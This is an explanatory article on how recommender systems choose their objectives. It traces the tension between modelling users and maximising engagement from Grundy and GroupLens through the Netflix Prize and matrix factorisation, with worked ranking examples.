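# Design objectives of personalisation and recommender systems: understanding users versus maximising engagement

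## What it means for a recommender system to have an objective

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as videos, posts, songs, products, hotels or other people. Recommender systems produce YouTube's home page, TikTok's "For You" feed, Netflix's film suggestions and Amazon's product suggestions. Two people see different lists because the software keeps a user model for each person and uses it whenever that person opens the page. A user model is a stored representation of a person's interests, knowledge or goals.

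A recommender system ranks items by giving each one a score and putting the highest scores first. Its ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build it to maximise, such as the star rating the person would give, the chance of a click, the minutes of viewing, or the chance of a favourable answer to a survey. These quantities often rise and fall together, but when they favour different items, somebody has to choose which one to maximise.

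### What happens when somebody opens a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published large parts of its code, so its "For You" timeline is a convenient example. Other large platforms work in much the same way, according to *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022), which draws on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, press investigations and leaked documents.

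The system begins by gathering candidates. A platform may hold billions of items, too many for a large model to examine while the user waits. Moderation filters remove material that breaks the platform's rules, and then a quick, rough search narrows the rest to posts that might interest this person. Thorburn and colleagues give about 500 as a typical number. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows one post through the code that X released in 2025 and puts the figure there at about 1,700, including posts from accounts the person follows and from accounts they don't.

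Next, a machine-learning model estimates how likely the person is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. The documentation that X (2026) issued with a later release lists fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that these estimates are based largely on how similar users responded to similar posts, and that past behaviour is the main evidence that users or posts are similar.

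The system then turns the predictions into a score. It multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the products:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

The scoring formula, which engineers call a value model, gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks and reports. The system may then apply further multipliers to the score. For example, the post that Bekavac and Mayer traced was a reply by somebody the viewer did not follow. The code's default settings multiply the score by 0.75 for each of these reasons, which leaves 0.5625 of the original.

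The system can then rank the candidates, though it rarely uses those scores alone. X's 2026 model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so ranking by score alone could place ten posts by the same author in a row. A separate step lowers the scores of posts by repeated authors, and other software inserts the advertisements.

The system logs a person's responses as they scroll. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of responses to more than half a million videos. Engineers train the next version of the prediction model on such logs, and the cycle repeats. The logs are a skewed sample because they contain responses only to items an earlier version recommended, and people pay more attention to items at the top.

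Each stage of this chain has its own standard of success. The candidate search succeeds if the right posts are somewhere among the hundreds it passes on, while the final ranking succeeds if it puts them in the first few places. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, can make it better at ranking but worse at candidate search. According to *Gryphon-v2* (2026), separate goals for each stage also make it hard to optimise the final list as a whole. Several companies are therefore trying a single model in place of the chain, and *TGR* (2026) describes Tencent's attempt.

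### Four levels at which people set an objective

"The platform maximises engagement" is ambiguous. It may refer to the company's public promise, the metric its executives watch, the outcome a model learns to predict, or the formula that orders the feed. People set each of these separately.

A recommender system's stated purpose is what the company tells its users it is for. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy (2025), in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, note that platforms commonly promise content that users "find interesting". A log of users' behaviour does not directly show whether they found the content interesting.

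The headline metric is the number by which a company judges itself and its teams, such as revenue, daily active users, or retention, the share of users who are still using the service after a given period. TikTok's are retention and time spent, according to *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened. The institute later talked to product managers and designers, and found that companies often tie employees' performance measures and incentives closely to engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy conclude that because advertising pays for most of these services, metrics such as session length represent attention that the company can sell, so feeds serve advertisers first and users second. Narayanan instead treats engagement as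 a stand-in for several goals, including keeping users happy, and adds that developers know its limits.

The training label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether a person clicked on a post. At this level the only aim is accuracy. A model that predicts abuse reports perfectly is a good model, but using it doesn't imply that the platform wants more abuse reports.

The ranking score encodes what the platform wants, item by item. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish estimating how users would react, which is a forecasting task, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement the platform makes. The platform can change that judgement without changing the forecasts. X's published weight on a predicted reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in August 2026.

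This distinction is less clear in some designs. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which engineers first assign a value to each kind of past behaviour and then train a neural network to predict that value directly. The finished system has no visible weighted sum of likes and replies, but the labels used to train it still contain the engineers' judgement of what each behaviour is worth.

The four levels can conflict, mostly because the higher ones are too slow and too coarse to guide a single decision. Narayanan points out that there is no good method for connecting one post shown at one moment to its long-term effect, so engineers have to guess which weights will serve the headline metric. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and found no consensus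 on how to make that guess well. Testing weights by experiment would take many large, long trials, while estimating them from ordinary usage data mixes up the effect of the feed with differences between the people who use it. Because the weights are guesses, a ranking score can fail to serve the headline metric even when every prediction in it is accurate.

Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, gives an example from music. Playing famous artists whom listeners already know is a safe way to reduce skipped tracks, but those listeners discover little and may eventually leave. The system then gets fewer skips but does worse at its purpose, helping people find music, and on its headline metric, keeping subscribers.

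An outsider may be able to inspect one level but not the next. In the 2025 release of X's code, Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights, all with a default of 0.0 because X kept the working values elsewhere. The release showed which reactions the system predicted but not which of them it rewarded.

### Evidence about what a person wants

All these numbers start from explicit or implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is what users deliberately tell the system about an item, such as a star rating or a press of "not interested". Implicit feedback is what the system infers from behaviour, such as viewing time. Implicit feedback is far more plentiful because it takes no effort from the user. On most of the platforms represented at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, only a few per cent of users ever used any control over ranking other than choosing whom to follow.

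A second pair of terms comes from economics. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what a person is taken to want because they chose it. The two pairs overlap only partly. A "like" is a deliberate act, which makes it look explicit, but other users can see it, and partly for that reason Cunningham and colleagues class it as engagement rather than as a control. Moehring and colleagues list purchases as stated preferences, although an economist would call them the textbook case of revealed preference. The same report also lists purchases as ambiguous because people buy on impulse.

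Whichever sort of evidence a company uses, it ends up measuring a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. YouTube engineers, quoted by Edelson, Haugen and McCoy, have said that recommendation often involves "solving a surrogate problem" and applying the result to the original one. A proxy can work well, but its meaning depends on its context. Thorburn and colleagues observe that if designers enlarge the "like" button, more people press it and the company learns less from each press.

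The choice of proxy also affects what kind of material a feed shows. Edelson (2025) argues in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that people tend to end intense sessions sooner, whether the intensity is pleasant or not, and that platforms that maximise viewing time therefore tend to show milder material than platforms that maximise comments and shares.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. On a platform, these people include everyone who publishes there. Creators ask their followers for likes because they believe the ranking rewards likes, and shops enter customers in a prize draw for resharing a post. The numbers of likes and reshares go up, but they no longer reflect what they did before.

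### How engineers compare two versions

The easiest way for a team to test whether a new version of its system is better is offline evaluation, which doesn't involve showing users anything new. The team hides some of the recorded responses, has each version predict them, and compares the errors. For star ratings, the error is usually measured as root mean squared error (RMSE). Most academic research uses offline evaluation because few academics have a live service to experiment on.

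Recorded ratings are a skewed sample. People tend to try what they expect to like, and they rate what they love or hate more often than what they feel indifferent about, so a system that predicts the recorded ratings well may do badly on everything else. Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad recommendation. *Recommender Systems* (Jannach et al., 2016) gives the example of a restaurant with a Michelin star. Most diners may give it five stars, but a traveller on a tight budget may still be annoyed to see it recommended.

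The expensive method is an A/B test, which compares two versions of a system on randomly assigned live users. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies typically run one for a week or two before deciding on a launch, and may also withhold new features from a holdout group for six to twelve months and compare it with everyone else. Random assignment makes an A/B test much better evidence of a change's effects than an offline score, but it doesn't help a company choose what to measure. A test on clicks finds the version that gets more clicks, and a two-week test won't detect that listeners get bored in the third month.

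### Four videos

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. A system has four candidate videos for one person: a long documentary (A), a celebrity clip with a lurid thumbnail (B), a compilation of sports bloopers (C), and a short lesson on fixing a dripping tap (D). An impression is one showing of an item to one person, whether or not they click. The last column gives the chance that the person, if asked after watching, would say the video was "worth my time".

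| Video | Predicted rating (out of 5) | Click probability | Expected minutes per impression | Probability of "worth my time" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **4.6** | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| B | 2.9 | **0.30** | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| C | 3.4 | 0.15 | **1.8** | 0.40 |
| D | 4.2 | 0.12 | 0.48 | **0.90** |

A system shows the documentary first if it maximises predicted rating, the celebrity clip if it maximises clicks, the bloopers if it maximises expected viewing time, and the tap video if it maximises the predicted survey answer. These choices would still differ if every prediction were perfect.

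The columns also cover different groups of people. Clicks and minutes are averages over everyone who saw the thumbnail, while the rating and the survey answer describe somebody who has already watched. Dividing minutes by click probability gives the time a person stays after clicking, which is twenty minutes for A, two for B, twelve for C and four for D. The documentary holds its viewers well, but few people click on it. If the engineers multiply the survey probability by the click probability to estimate how often showing a thumbnail leads someone to a video worth watching, D stays first at 0.108, but A drops from second place to last, at 0.04.

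Combining the columns into one score still leaves a choice, because someone has to set the weight. Suppose the score is the survey probability plus 0.3 for every expected minute. A then ranks first with 1.10, just ahead of D with 1.04, although A has the highest value in neither column. Raising the weight to 0.6 puts C first, with 1.48 against 1.40 for A, even though the person, the videos and the predictions are unchanged.

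Which of these numbers best stands for what a person wants, and who decides?

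## 1979–1997: modelling users and filtering on their behalf

The first designers of personalised software wanted to model each user's needs and tastes rather than maximise a metric. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) begins with a person who asks a librarian for books about China. The right books depend on whether the person is a child who has just seen a television programme, a student with a term paper, a tourist or a scholar. The librarian works this out from the person's appearance, a few questions and general knowledge of what such people are like. Elaine Rich built Grundy, a program to do the same job for novels, during her research at Carnegie Mellon University.

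### Grundy

Rich chose to ask users very little and infer the rest, because she thought long questionnaires were annoying and their answers unreliable. She cited psychological experiments suggesting that people are bad at reporting their own thought processes, and others suggesting that people describe themselves by whatever sets them apart from the group they are in. So the argument against trusting stated preferences dates from the start of the field.

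Grundy made its inferences from stereotypes, bundles of predictions about a kind of person. Each prediction had a trait, a value (usually from −5 to 5) and a confidence from 0 to 1,000. The "sports person" stereotype, for example, gave a taste for thrills the value 5 with confidence 700, and a taste for romance the value −5 with confidence 500. A stereotype became active when the user did something Rich had listed as a trigger, such as typing a male first name, choosing a particular word to describe himself, or answering that he never watched television. One stereotype could also activate another. For example, "scientist" activated "educated person" with confidence 900. Every new user began with a stereotype called "any person", whose middling values had such low confidence that almost any evidence replaced them.

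Active stereotypes often predicted different values for the same trait. For numerical traits, Grundy averaged the values, weighted by confidence, and lowered the confidence rating of the result. One woman told the program that she was a feminist and an intellectual. The feminist stereotype alone predicted a piety of −5 with confidence 800, but combined with the stereotypes for women and intellectuals it produced −3 with confidence 423. The user model recorded which stereotypes had contributed to each value.

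A sample session shows how Grundy handled a mistake. A user named John Greene described himself with a dozen or so words, including "humorous", "eccentric" and "Jewish". Grundy inferred from "Jewish" that he was politically liberal and interested in religion, and it suggested *Earth Angels*, a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. He said no. Grundy then asked about its reasons for the choice, roughly from the least certain to the most, starting with character development and moving through romance and politics to the relationship of man to God. The last was the problem, so Grundy corrected that trait and stopped asking. It then suggested *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which he had read and liked, and *The Crying of Lot 49*, which he thought sounded good.

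Rich also wanted the stereotypes themselves to learn, since she had written them with almost no data. When evidence about a user agreed with a stereotype's prediction, Grundy raised its confidence in that prediction and in the triggers that had activated the stereotype. When the evidence conflicted, it lowered its confidence in both, because it could not tell which was at fault. Low confidence rose easily and high confidence slowly. The predicted value also moved a little towards the new evidence:

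new value = (*c* × old value + value suggested by the evidence) / (*c* + 1)

Here *c* is a constant, which Rich kept large so that a few unusual users could not distort the system. If *c* were 19, evidence from one user for a value of 1 would lower a stereotype's value from 5 to only 4.8. Even so, the "man" stereotype changed noticeably over about twenty users. It came to predict less interest in suspense and fast plots, because the men who tried Grundy were mostly intellectuals who also liked philosophical novels.

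In an evaluation with 23 people, users said that they might like 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose using its model of them (72 per cent), compared with 54 of 114 books picked at random (47 per cent). Users judged only a short description of each book, and nobody checked whether they enjoyed the book itself. Grundy also used the model to decide which features of a book to describe, whereas the random books were described using randomly chosen features. Some of the 25-point gap may therefore come from better descriptions rather than better choices of book.

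For the next decade researchers mostly tried to make such models richer. Sparck Jones (1989), in *Realism about user modelling*, examined the widespread assumption behind this work, "the more user model the better". The systems that came next relied only on a record of what the user and others had approved of, without a theory of what the user was like.

### Information overload

Rich's reader had wanted help finding something, but by the early 1990s designers were describing users who received more electronic mail than they could read. Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues (1992), at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wrote in *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* of users "inundated by a huge stream of incoming documents". Mailing lists helped somewhat, but nobody's interests matched a set of lists exactly, and keyword filters could not tell a good message from a bad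 one.

Their system, Tapestry, let people attach reactions to the messages they read and let other people's filters use those reactions. Goldberg and his co-workers called this collaborative filtering. The term now usually means predicting one person's response to an item from other people's responses, but Tapestry made no predictions and relied on rules its users wrote. A user without time to read a busy technical newsgroup might know that Smith, Jones and O'Brien read all of it and replied to the interesting messages. That user could ask for every document that any of the three had replied to, which made replies an early form of implicit feedback. Because Smith might not reply until hours after a message arrived, Tapestry had to run each filter repeatedly over its whole store of documents.

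A Tapestry user could read the rule, change it and know whose judgement it relied on. However, the user had to know which colleagues to trust, which is feasible in one laboratory but much harder among strangers.

Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, reported that Usenet, a worldwide network of more than 8,000 public discussion boards, carried over 100 megabytes a day. They also reported that readers often found sifting through the messages so frustrating that they gave up. In their own pilot test, four people at the University of Minnesota tried to share the work of rating messages on a film board, but stopped because even a quarter of the daily messages was more than they would read.

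Shardanand and Maes (1995) gave the same justification in *Social Information Filtering* for Ringo, a music recommender they built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They wrote that the volume of books, films, news and advertisements was far more than anyone could filter alone. The argument is weaker for Ringo, which introduced its users to more albums, than for Usenet filters, which removed some of the messages that subscribers received. "Overload" had come to cover any choice among more items than a person could examine, which describes nearly every shop, library and website. Overload is a good reason to have some filter, but it does not determine what the filter should favour or who should control it.

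### Predicting a rating from other people's ratings

GroupLens removed the need to know whom to trust. Readers scored each article from 1 to 5 under a pseudonym, and a server compared everyone's scores on the assumption that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again. Its prediction for a reader *a* and a new article is:

prediction = r̄ₐ + Σ wᵤ(rᵤ − r̄ᵤ) / Σ |wᵤ|

The first term, r̄ₐ, is the reader's average rating. For every other user *u* who has rated the article, the server subtracts the user's average rating r̄ᵤ from their rating of the article, rᵤ, which shows whether they rated it above or below their average. It multiplies the difference by the weight wᵤ, the correlation between the reader's and that user's past ratings, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (matching tastes). It then adds up the results and divides by the sum of the weights'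 absolute values.

Suppose three people have rated the same four articles, and the server has to predict Ana's rating of a fifth. The numbers are invented.

| | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Article 4 | Average of 1–4 | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Ana's ratings differ from her average by +2, −2, +1 and −1, and Ben's differ from his by +1, −1, +1 and −1. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding gives 6. To get the correlation, the server divides by the square root of the product of their summed squares, √(10 × 4), which gives about 0.95. For Cleo the same steps give −6 / √(10 × 10), or −0.6. The prediction is then:

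3 + [0.95 × (5 − 4) + (−0.6) × (1 − 3)] / (0.95 + 0.6) = 3 + 2.15 / 1.55 ≈ 4.4

A plain average of Ben's 5 and Cleo's 1 would have been 3. Cleo's dislike raises Ana's prediction more than Ben's approval does, because Ben rates generously and his 5 was only one point above his average. The method needs many shared ratings to work. If two people have rated only two articles in common, their correlation must be 1 or −1 (or undefined, if either gave both articles the same score), whatever their real tastes. The Minnesota testers noticed a start-up period before the predictions became useful.

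Resnick and colleagues let each news-reading program use predictions in its own way. One kept articles in their order of arrival and showed the score in an extra column. Another moved discussions with high scores to the top. Because prediction and ranking were separate, a reader who disliked one program's ranking could switch to another program and keep the predictions.

Ringo applied the same idea to music. It sent new users a list of 125 artists to score from 1 ("pass the earplugs") to 7 ("can't live without it"), and told them to judge how much they liked listening to each artist, ignoring musical skill and originality. It then predicted which artists they would love and, on request, which they would hate. Shardanand and Maes contrasted Ringo with Grundy. Rich had to write each of Grundy's stereotypes by hand, whereas every Ringo user served as a stereotype that other users could partly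 fit.

They compared four prediction methods offline by hiding a fifth of the ratings from 1,000 users and predicting them. The best method was a variant of the correlation formula that measured ratings from the midpoint of the scale, 4, instead of from each person's average. Its predictions were off by 1.1 points on average, compared with 1.3 points when everybody was given the artist's average score. The artist averages did well mainly on artists about whom people were lukewarm. Recommendations are worth having for artists whom users love or hate, and for those the best method reduced the error from 1.8 points to 1.2.

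The GroupLens designers planned to use the same kind of test, which became a public contest in the next decade. They asked the participants in their next trial to read and rate every article in a common set, so that one method's recommendations would not skew the sample.

### Reading time as a favour to the reader

Rating articles takes effort, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Resnick and colleagues pointed out that each reader does best by waiting for others to rate first, so a community will produce fewer ratings than it needs. They considered paying people to rate, or cutting off predictions for those who contributed too little. Using reading time in place of ratings could avoid the problem, because it required no extra effort from readers.

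The first GroupLens programs logged the seconds a reader spent on each article but did not use them in predictions. In the same year, Japanese researchers Masahiro Morita and Yoichi Shinoda reported an experiment in which eight people read Usenet over six weeks and spent longer on the articles they found interesting. After a larger Usenet trial, the GroupLens team reported in 1997 that predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as those based on explicit ratings.

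In this setting, using reading time seemed to benefit readers. It spared them the chore of rating articles and gave newcomers useful predictions sooner, and the system was meant to cut the hours they spent sifting. Nobody involved earned more if people read for longer. Just as important, reading time was only evidence of the rating a person would have given. Ranking articles by the minutes people are likely to spend on them is a different use of the same measurement, and it would place a rambling article that takes ten minutes to understand above a clear one that takes two. The sample record that Resnick and colleagues printed to show their data format happens to illustrate the risk, since the reader spent twelve seconds on an article rated 1 and only seven on an article rated 2.

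### The first dispute over control

Pattie Maes, Ringo's co-author, thought recommenders were the first of a larger family of programs, which she called software agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records her debate with Ben Shneiderman, an interface design specialist at the University of Maryland. In it, she defined an agent as software that knows a person's habits and interests, takes the initiative, keeps running while the person does other things, and adapts as the person's interests change. One of her examples was Kasbah, an experimental marketplace where a student could tell an agent to sell a used CD for $12, accept no less than $9, and hold out for two months.

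Maes argued that computer users were overloaded and, like anyone with too much to do, would want to delegate. Computers had once held only what their owners put there, but the web was vast, unstructured and always changing, and its new users had no training. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for the job, and that, similarly, "users sometimes want to be couch-potatoes" and have a film suggested to them.

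Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for software in which people act on visible objects and see the results at once. His FilmFinder plotted about 1,500 films as coloured dots by year and popularity, and let users filter them by length, genre and actor. He argued that people who can see all the possibilities and predict what each control will do remain responsible for their choices. He thought that talk of intelligent agents encouraged designers to neglect the interface and the public to blame computers for human errors.

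Both made concessions. Maes said that agents complemented good interfaces rather than replacing them, that users had to be able to understand and overrule them, and that she worked on problems where a mistake, such as suggesting a dull web page, did little harm. Shneiderman praised collaborative filtering and conceded "half a point", accepting that clever algorithms could adapt "below the table" as long as the controls above it stayed predictable. He compared this to a car engine, which adjusts itself constantly while the driver just presses the pedal.

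The engine comparison leaves out how hard it is to judge a recommender's results. A driver knows at once whether the car has sped up, but someone looking at ten suggested films can't tell which better ones the algorithm left out, so predictable controls are a poor way to check what the algorithm is doing. FilmFinder avoided this problem by showing every film, but that only works for a collection that fits on a screen and has tidy categories. Maes had made this point about the web. Horvitz later proposed principles for combining the two approaches and illustrated them with an assistant for scheduling meetings.

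Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who worked on virtual reality, rejected agents altogether. His 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* called the idea "both wrong and evil". He argued that an agent holds a "cartoon model" of its user and shows the user a world drawn to match, which then confirms the model. In his example, an agent classifies someone interested in Balinese ritual as interested in travel, and the person is soon watching a travel game show. He worried more that people would simplify themselves to suit the software. *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece for *Wired*, compared this with the way people already arranged their lives to get good credit ratings from crude databases. Both essays also predicted that advertisers would learn to manipulate agents. The second added that ordinary people, who lack the advertisers' knowledge of how agents work, would become invisible.

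Maes accepted part of the charge about simplification. She replied that people who delegate car repairs never learn about cars, but they learn about other things. Learning other things makes up for lost skills better than it makes up for a change in people's tastes, which is what Lanier feared. But Lanier's evidence was thin, consisting mostly of his impression that owners of Apple's Newton, a handheld computer, changed their behaviour to make it look smart. According to Lanier, Nicholas Negroponte, a prominent champion of agents, thought the argument so misleading that he called it "irresponsible" to make it in public. No one in the published debate answered the warning about advertisers.

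### Models that users can correct

If people could see and edit the profile an agent kept of them, Lanier wrote, "Of course that would satisfy me!" He added that the program would then no longer be an agent, just a tool with settings.

Kobsa (1993) argued that because stereotypes are prone to error, users should be able to inspect and change the models built from them. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, made this the centre of her work. She began with teaching software and described the work in *The um Toolkit for Cooperative User Modeling* (1995). In a later summary, published in ERCIM's *Human Computer Interaction* (2001), she explained that her models keep the sources of each assumption about the user, so the interface can show the assumption, where the information came from and how the system interpreted it.

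Grundy's user model already stored the reasons for each trait, but only so that the program could resolve conflicts. Under Kay's approach, John Greene could have opened his profile, read that the program had classified him as a political liberal because he had typed "Jewish", and deleted the inference before it produced a recommendation.

Rich's doubts about self-knowledge apply here too, since people who describe themselves badly may also correct their profiles badly. But spotting a false statement is easier than describing oneself accurately, and a user who changes nothing is no worse off. Collaborative filtering created a harder problem, because users could easily read their own Ringo profiles, which were lists of ratings, but the recommendations depended on the ratings of many strangers whom Ringo did not identify. Changing one rating might change the whole group of users judged similar,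 with unforeseeable effects.

The two debaters, Maes and Shneiderman, agreed in principle that users should have access to the system's model of them. One of Maes's slides advised designers to "Make the user model available to the user". Shneiderman read it out with approval but said he did not see most builders of agents doing it. Companies returned to the idea in the 2020s with feeds that accept written instructions.

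### Commercial aims from the start

Companies were involved in this research from the beginning. Xerox gave Rich a grant and employed the builders of Tapestry. By the time Ringo opened to the public in July 1994, a subsidiary of the film company Paramount was selling Movie Select, a program that recommended films. Shardanand and Maes suggested that their technique could recommend "products", and Maes co-founded a company, Agents, Inc., to exploit it. Ringo grew into the company's website, Firefly. The company took the same name, and Microsoft bought it in 1998. When Maes defended agents in 1997, she was the co-founder of a business that sold them. Shneiderman teased her that he had searched the Firefly site for the word "agents" and found it only in the company's former name.

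None of these designers set out to make people stay longer. Their tests are better evidence of this than what they wrote about their motives, since researchers rarely tell their colleagues that they hope to hold people's attention. Rich counted books that people said they might like, and the GroupLens and Ringo researchers measured how well they could predict ratings.

The Ringo paper does contain one early step in that direction. Ringo passed 1,000 users in its first month and had 2,100 by September 1994, and its makers received fewer complaints about bad predictions as the database grew. They took the "growing group of regular 'customers'" as a sign that most people now found the service useful. They may well have been right, but they were treating repeat visits as proof of value. They also reported that people enjoyed coming back partly because the database and the recommendations kept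 changing, which would bring people back whether or not the recommendations were good.

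## 1998–2009: accuracy of predicted ratings becomes the goal

The builders of GroupLens and Ringo measured prediction error mainly to choose between formulas. Over the next decade, a small error on hidden ratings became the goal of most researchers in the field. Convenience was a major reason. Researchers without users of their own could now download other people's ratings, and in 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a large enough improvement in predicting them.

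### Two ways to average an error

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. RMSE squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. For *N* hidden ratings *r* and their predictions *r̂*:

MAE = Σ |r̂ − r| / N

RMSE = √[ Σ (r̂ − r)² / N ]

Squaring the errors makes large ones count for more. A model that is off by half a star on each of four films has an MAE and an RMSE of 0.5. A model that is exactly right on three films and off by two stars on the fourth also has an MAE of 0.5, but its RMSE is 1.0.

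The choice between absolute and squared error also affects what a model should predict when it is unsure. If 60 per cent of the people who share a viewer's tastes gave a film five stars and the rest gave it one, the median, 5, minimises the expected absolute error, while the mean, 3.4, minimises the expected squared error. A system that minimises RMSE and ranks by predicted rating will put this film below one that everybody gives 3.5, although the viewer would probably love the first film.

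### Shared data, and an early warning

Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, noted that researchers had published few comparisons of the competing methods. Working at Microsoft, they tested several methods on three datasets. Two recorded behaviour (visits to areas of Microsoft's website, and two weeks of American television viewing). The third contained film ratings from 0 to 5 that Digital Equipment Corporation had collected on its EachMovie site and shared with other researchers.

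Breese and colleagues thought that the right test depended on how a service presented its predictions. GroupLens displayed a score beside each article, so for services like it they used MAE. For services that show a ranked list, they estimated what the list was worth to the user:

value = Σ max(vⱼ − d, 0) / 2^((j − 1)/4)

Here vⱼ is the person's actual rating of the item in position *j*, and *d* is a neutral rating. The divisor reflects the chance that the person looks as far down the list as position *j*, which falls to one half at the fifth item.

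The two tests gave very different results. The table shows the scores on film ratings when each method had only two of a person's ratings to work from. A ranking score of 100 would mean the best possible order.

| Method | MAE (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian clustering | 1.127 | 38.06 |
| Bayesian network | 1.143 | 28.64 |
| Correlation | 1.257 | 41.60 |
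| Vector similarity | 2.113 | 42.45 |
| Most popular films for everyone | – | 30.80 |

Vector similarity, which treats unrated films as if the person had rated them zero, had by far the worst error but ranked films best. The Bayesian network, which predicts each film's rating from a few others, had nearly the lowest error but ranked films worse than a plain list of the most popular ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because Breese and colleagues saved time by training it on only the 300 most popular of some 1,600 films. But they trained the clustering model on the same 300, and it had about the same error and ranked films much better.

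Researchers could therefore have known from 1998 that prediction error was a poor guide to ranking. But error had a practical advantage, because mean absolute error (MAE) needs only the ratings, while a ranking score depends on guesses about how far down a list people read and which rating counts as neutral. According to the 2016 review *Recommender Systems*, the shared datasets also let researchers hold "bake-offs", comparing each new method with the last on the same data.

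In *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004), Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues reviewed these practices, starting with the tasks people bring to a recommender. Someone who wants one good film tonight, a lawyer who must find every relevant case and someone just browsing need different systems. They also computed many accuracy measures on one set of ratings and found roughly three groups. Measures agreed closely within a group but were uncorrelated across groups, so the choice of measure could determine which method performed best. They suspected that film predictions were approaching a "magic barrier", a limit set by the inconsistency of people's own ratings, at a mean absolute error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale.

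### The Netflix Prize

At the time, Netflix rented DVDs by post and could not see whether anyone watched them, so star ratings were its best evidence of what subscribers thought. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, spent the Christmas holiday of 2005 trying to improve the company's recommender, Cinematch, with spreadsheets. He concluded that the problem was beyond him, according to Caltech's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, and Netflix looked for outside help. Xavier Amatriain, who worked on recommendations at Netflix, later explained that the company wanted better recommendations but needed "a proxy question that was easier to evaluate and quantify". That proxy was the root mean squared error (RMSE) of the predicted rating (Amatriain, 2013, *Big & Personal*).

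The Netflix Prize contest opened on 2 October 2006. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) describe the data in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*. Netflix released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 titles between 1998 and 2005. Five customers had rated more than 10,000 titles each, while many had rated fewer than five. Almost half of all the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*.

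Netflix withheld another 2.8 million ratings, chosen from the most recent, and told contestants only which customer had rated which title and when. A public leaderboard showed each entry's score on one half of these ratings. Netflix used the other half to decide the prize, so that nobody could win by adjusting a model to the leaderboard.

Predicting each film's average rating for every user gave an RMSE of about 1.05. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9525 on the half of the held-out ratings used to judge the Netflix Prize. Winning required an RMSE at least 10 per cent lower, 0.8572 or less, which was a reduction of just under a tenth of a star.

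### Matrix factorisation

Netflix's data form a grid with a row for each customer and a column for each title, and 98.8 per cent of the cells are blank. GroupLens filled such blanks by comparing one person's row with another's. Matrix factorisation, the most successful single technique in the contest, describes each person and each film by a short list of numbers, called factors, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain the method, which their own team used. The prediction for person *u* and film *i* is:

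r̂ = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

The first three terms ignore how well a film matches a user's taste. In the paper's example, the average rating μ is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 higher than the average film (bᵢ), and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than the average user (bᵤ), so these terms predict a rating of 3.9. The last term adjusts this for Joe's taste. If the model used two factors, with invented values of 0.9 and −0.4 for *Titanic* and −0.5 and 0.5 for Joe, multiplying them pair by pair and adding the results would give −0.65, lowering the prediction to 3.25.

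Nobody supplies the factors. The software searches for the values that minimise a loss function, summed over the known ratings:

Σ (r − μ − bᵢ − bᵤ − qᵢ · pᵤ)² + λ (‖qᵢ‖² + ‖pᵤ‖² + bᵢ² + bᵤ²)

The first part is the squared error. The second is a penalty on large values, and the constant λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model would fit the known ratings too closely. With 50 factors, it has about 25 million numbers to set, including 50 for a customer who has rated only four films. It could reproduce those four ratings with extreme values that would predict a fifth badly. The penalty keeps predictions for such a customer near the average until there is enough evidence of unusual taste.

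One way to do the search is to take a single rating at a time, compute the error *e*, and adjust both lists by a small step γ:

qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ (e pᵤ − λ qᵢ)

pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ (e qᵢ − λ pᵤ)

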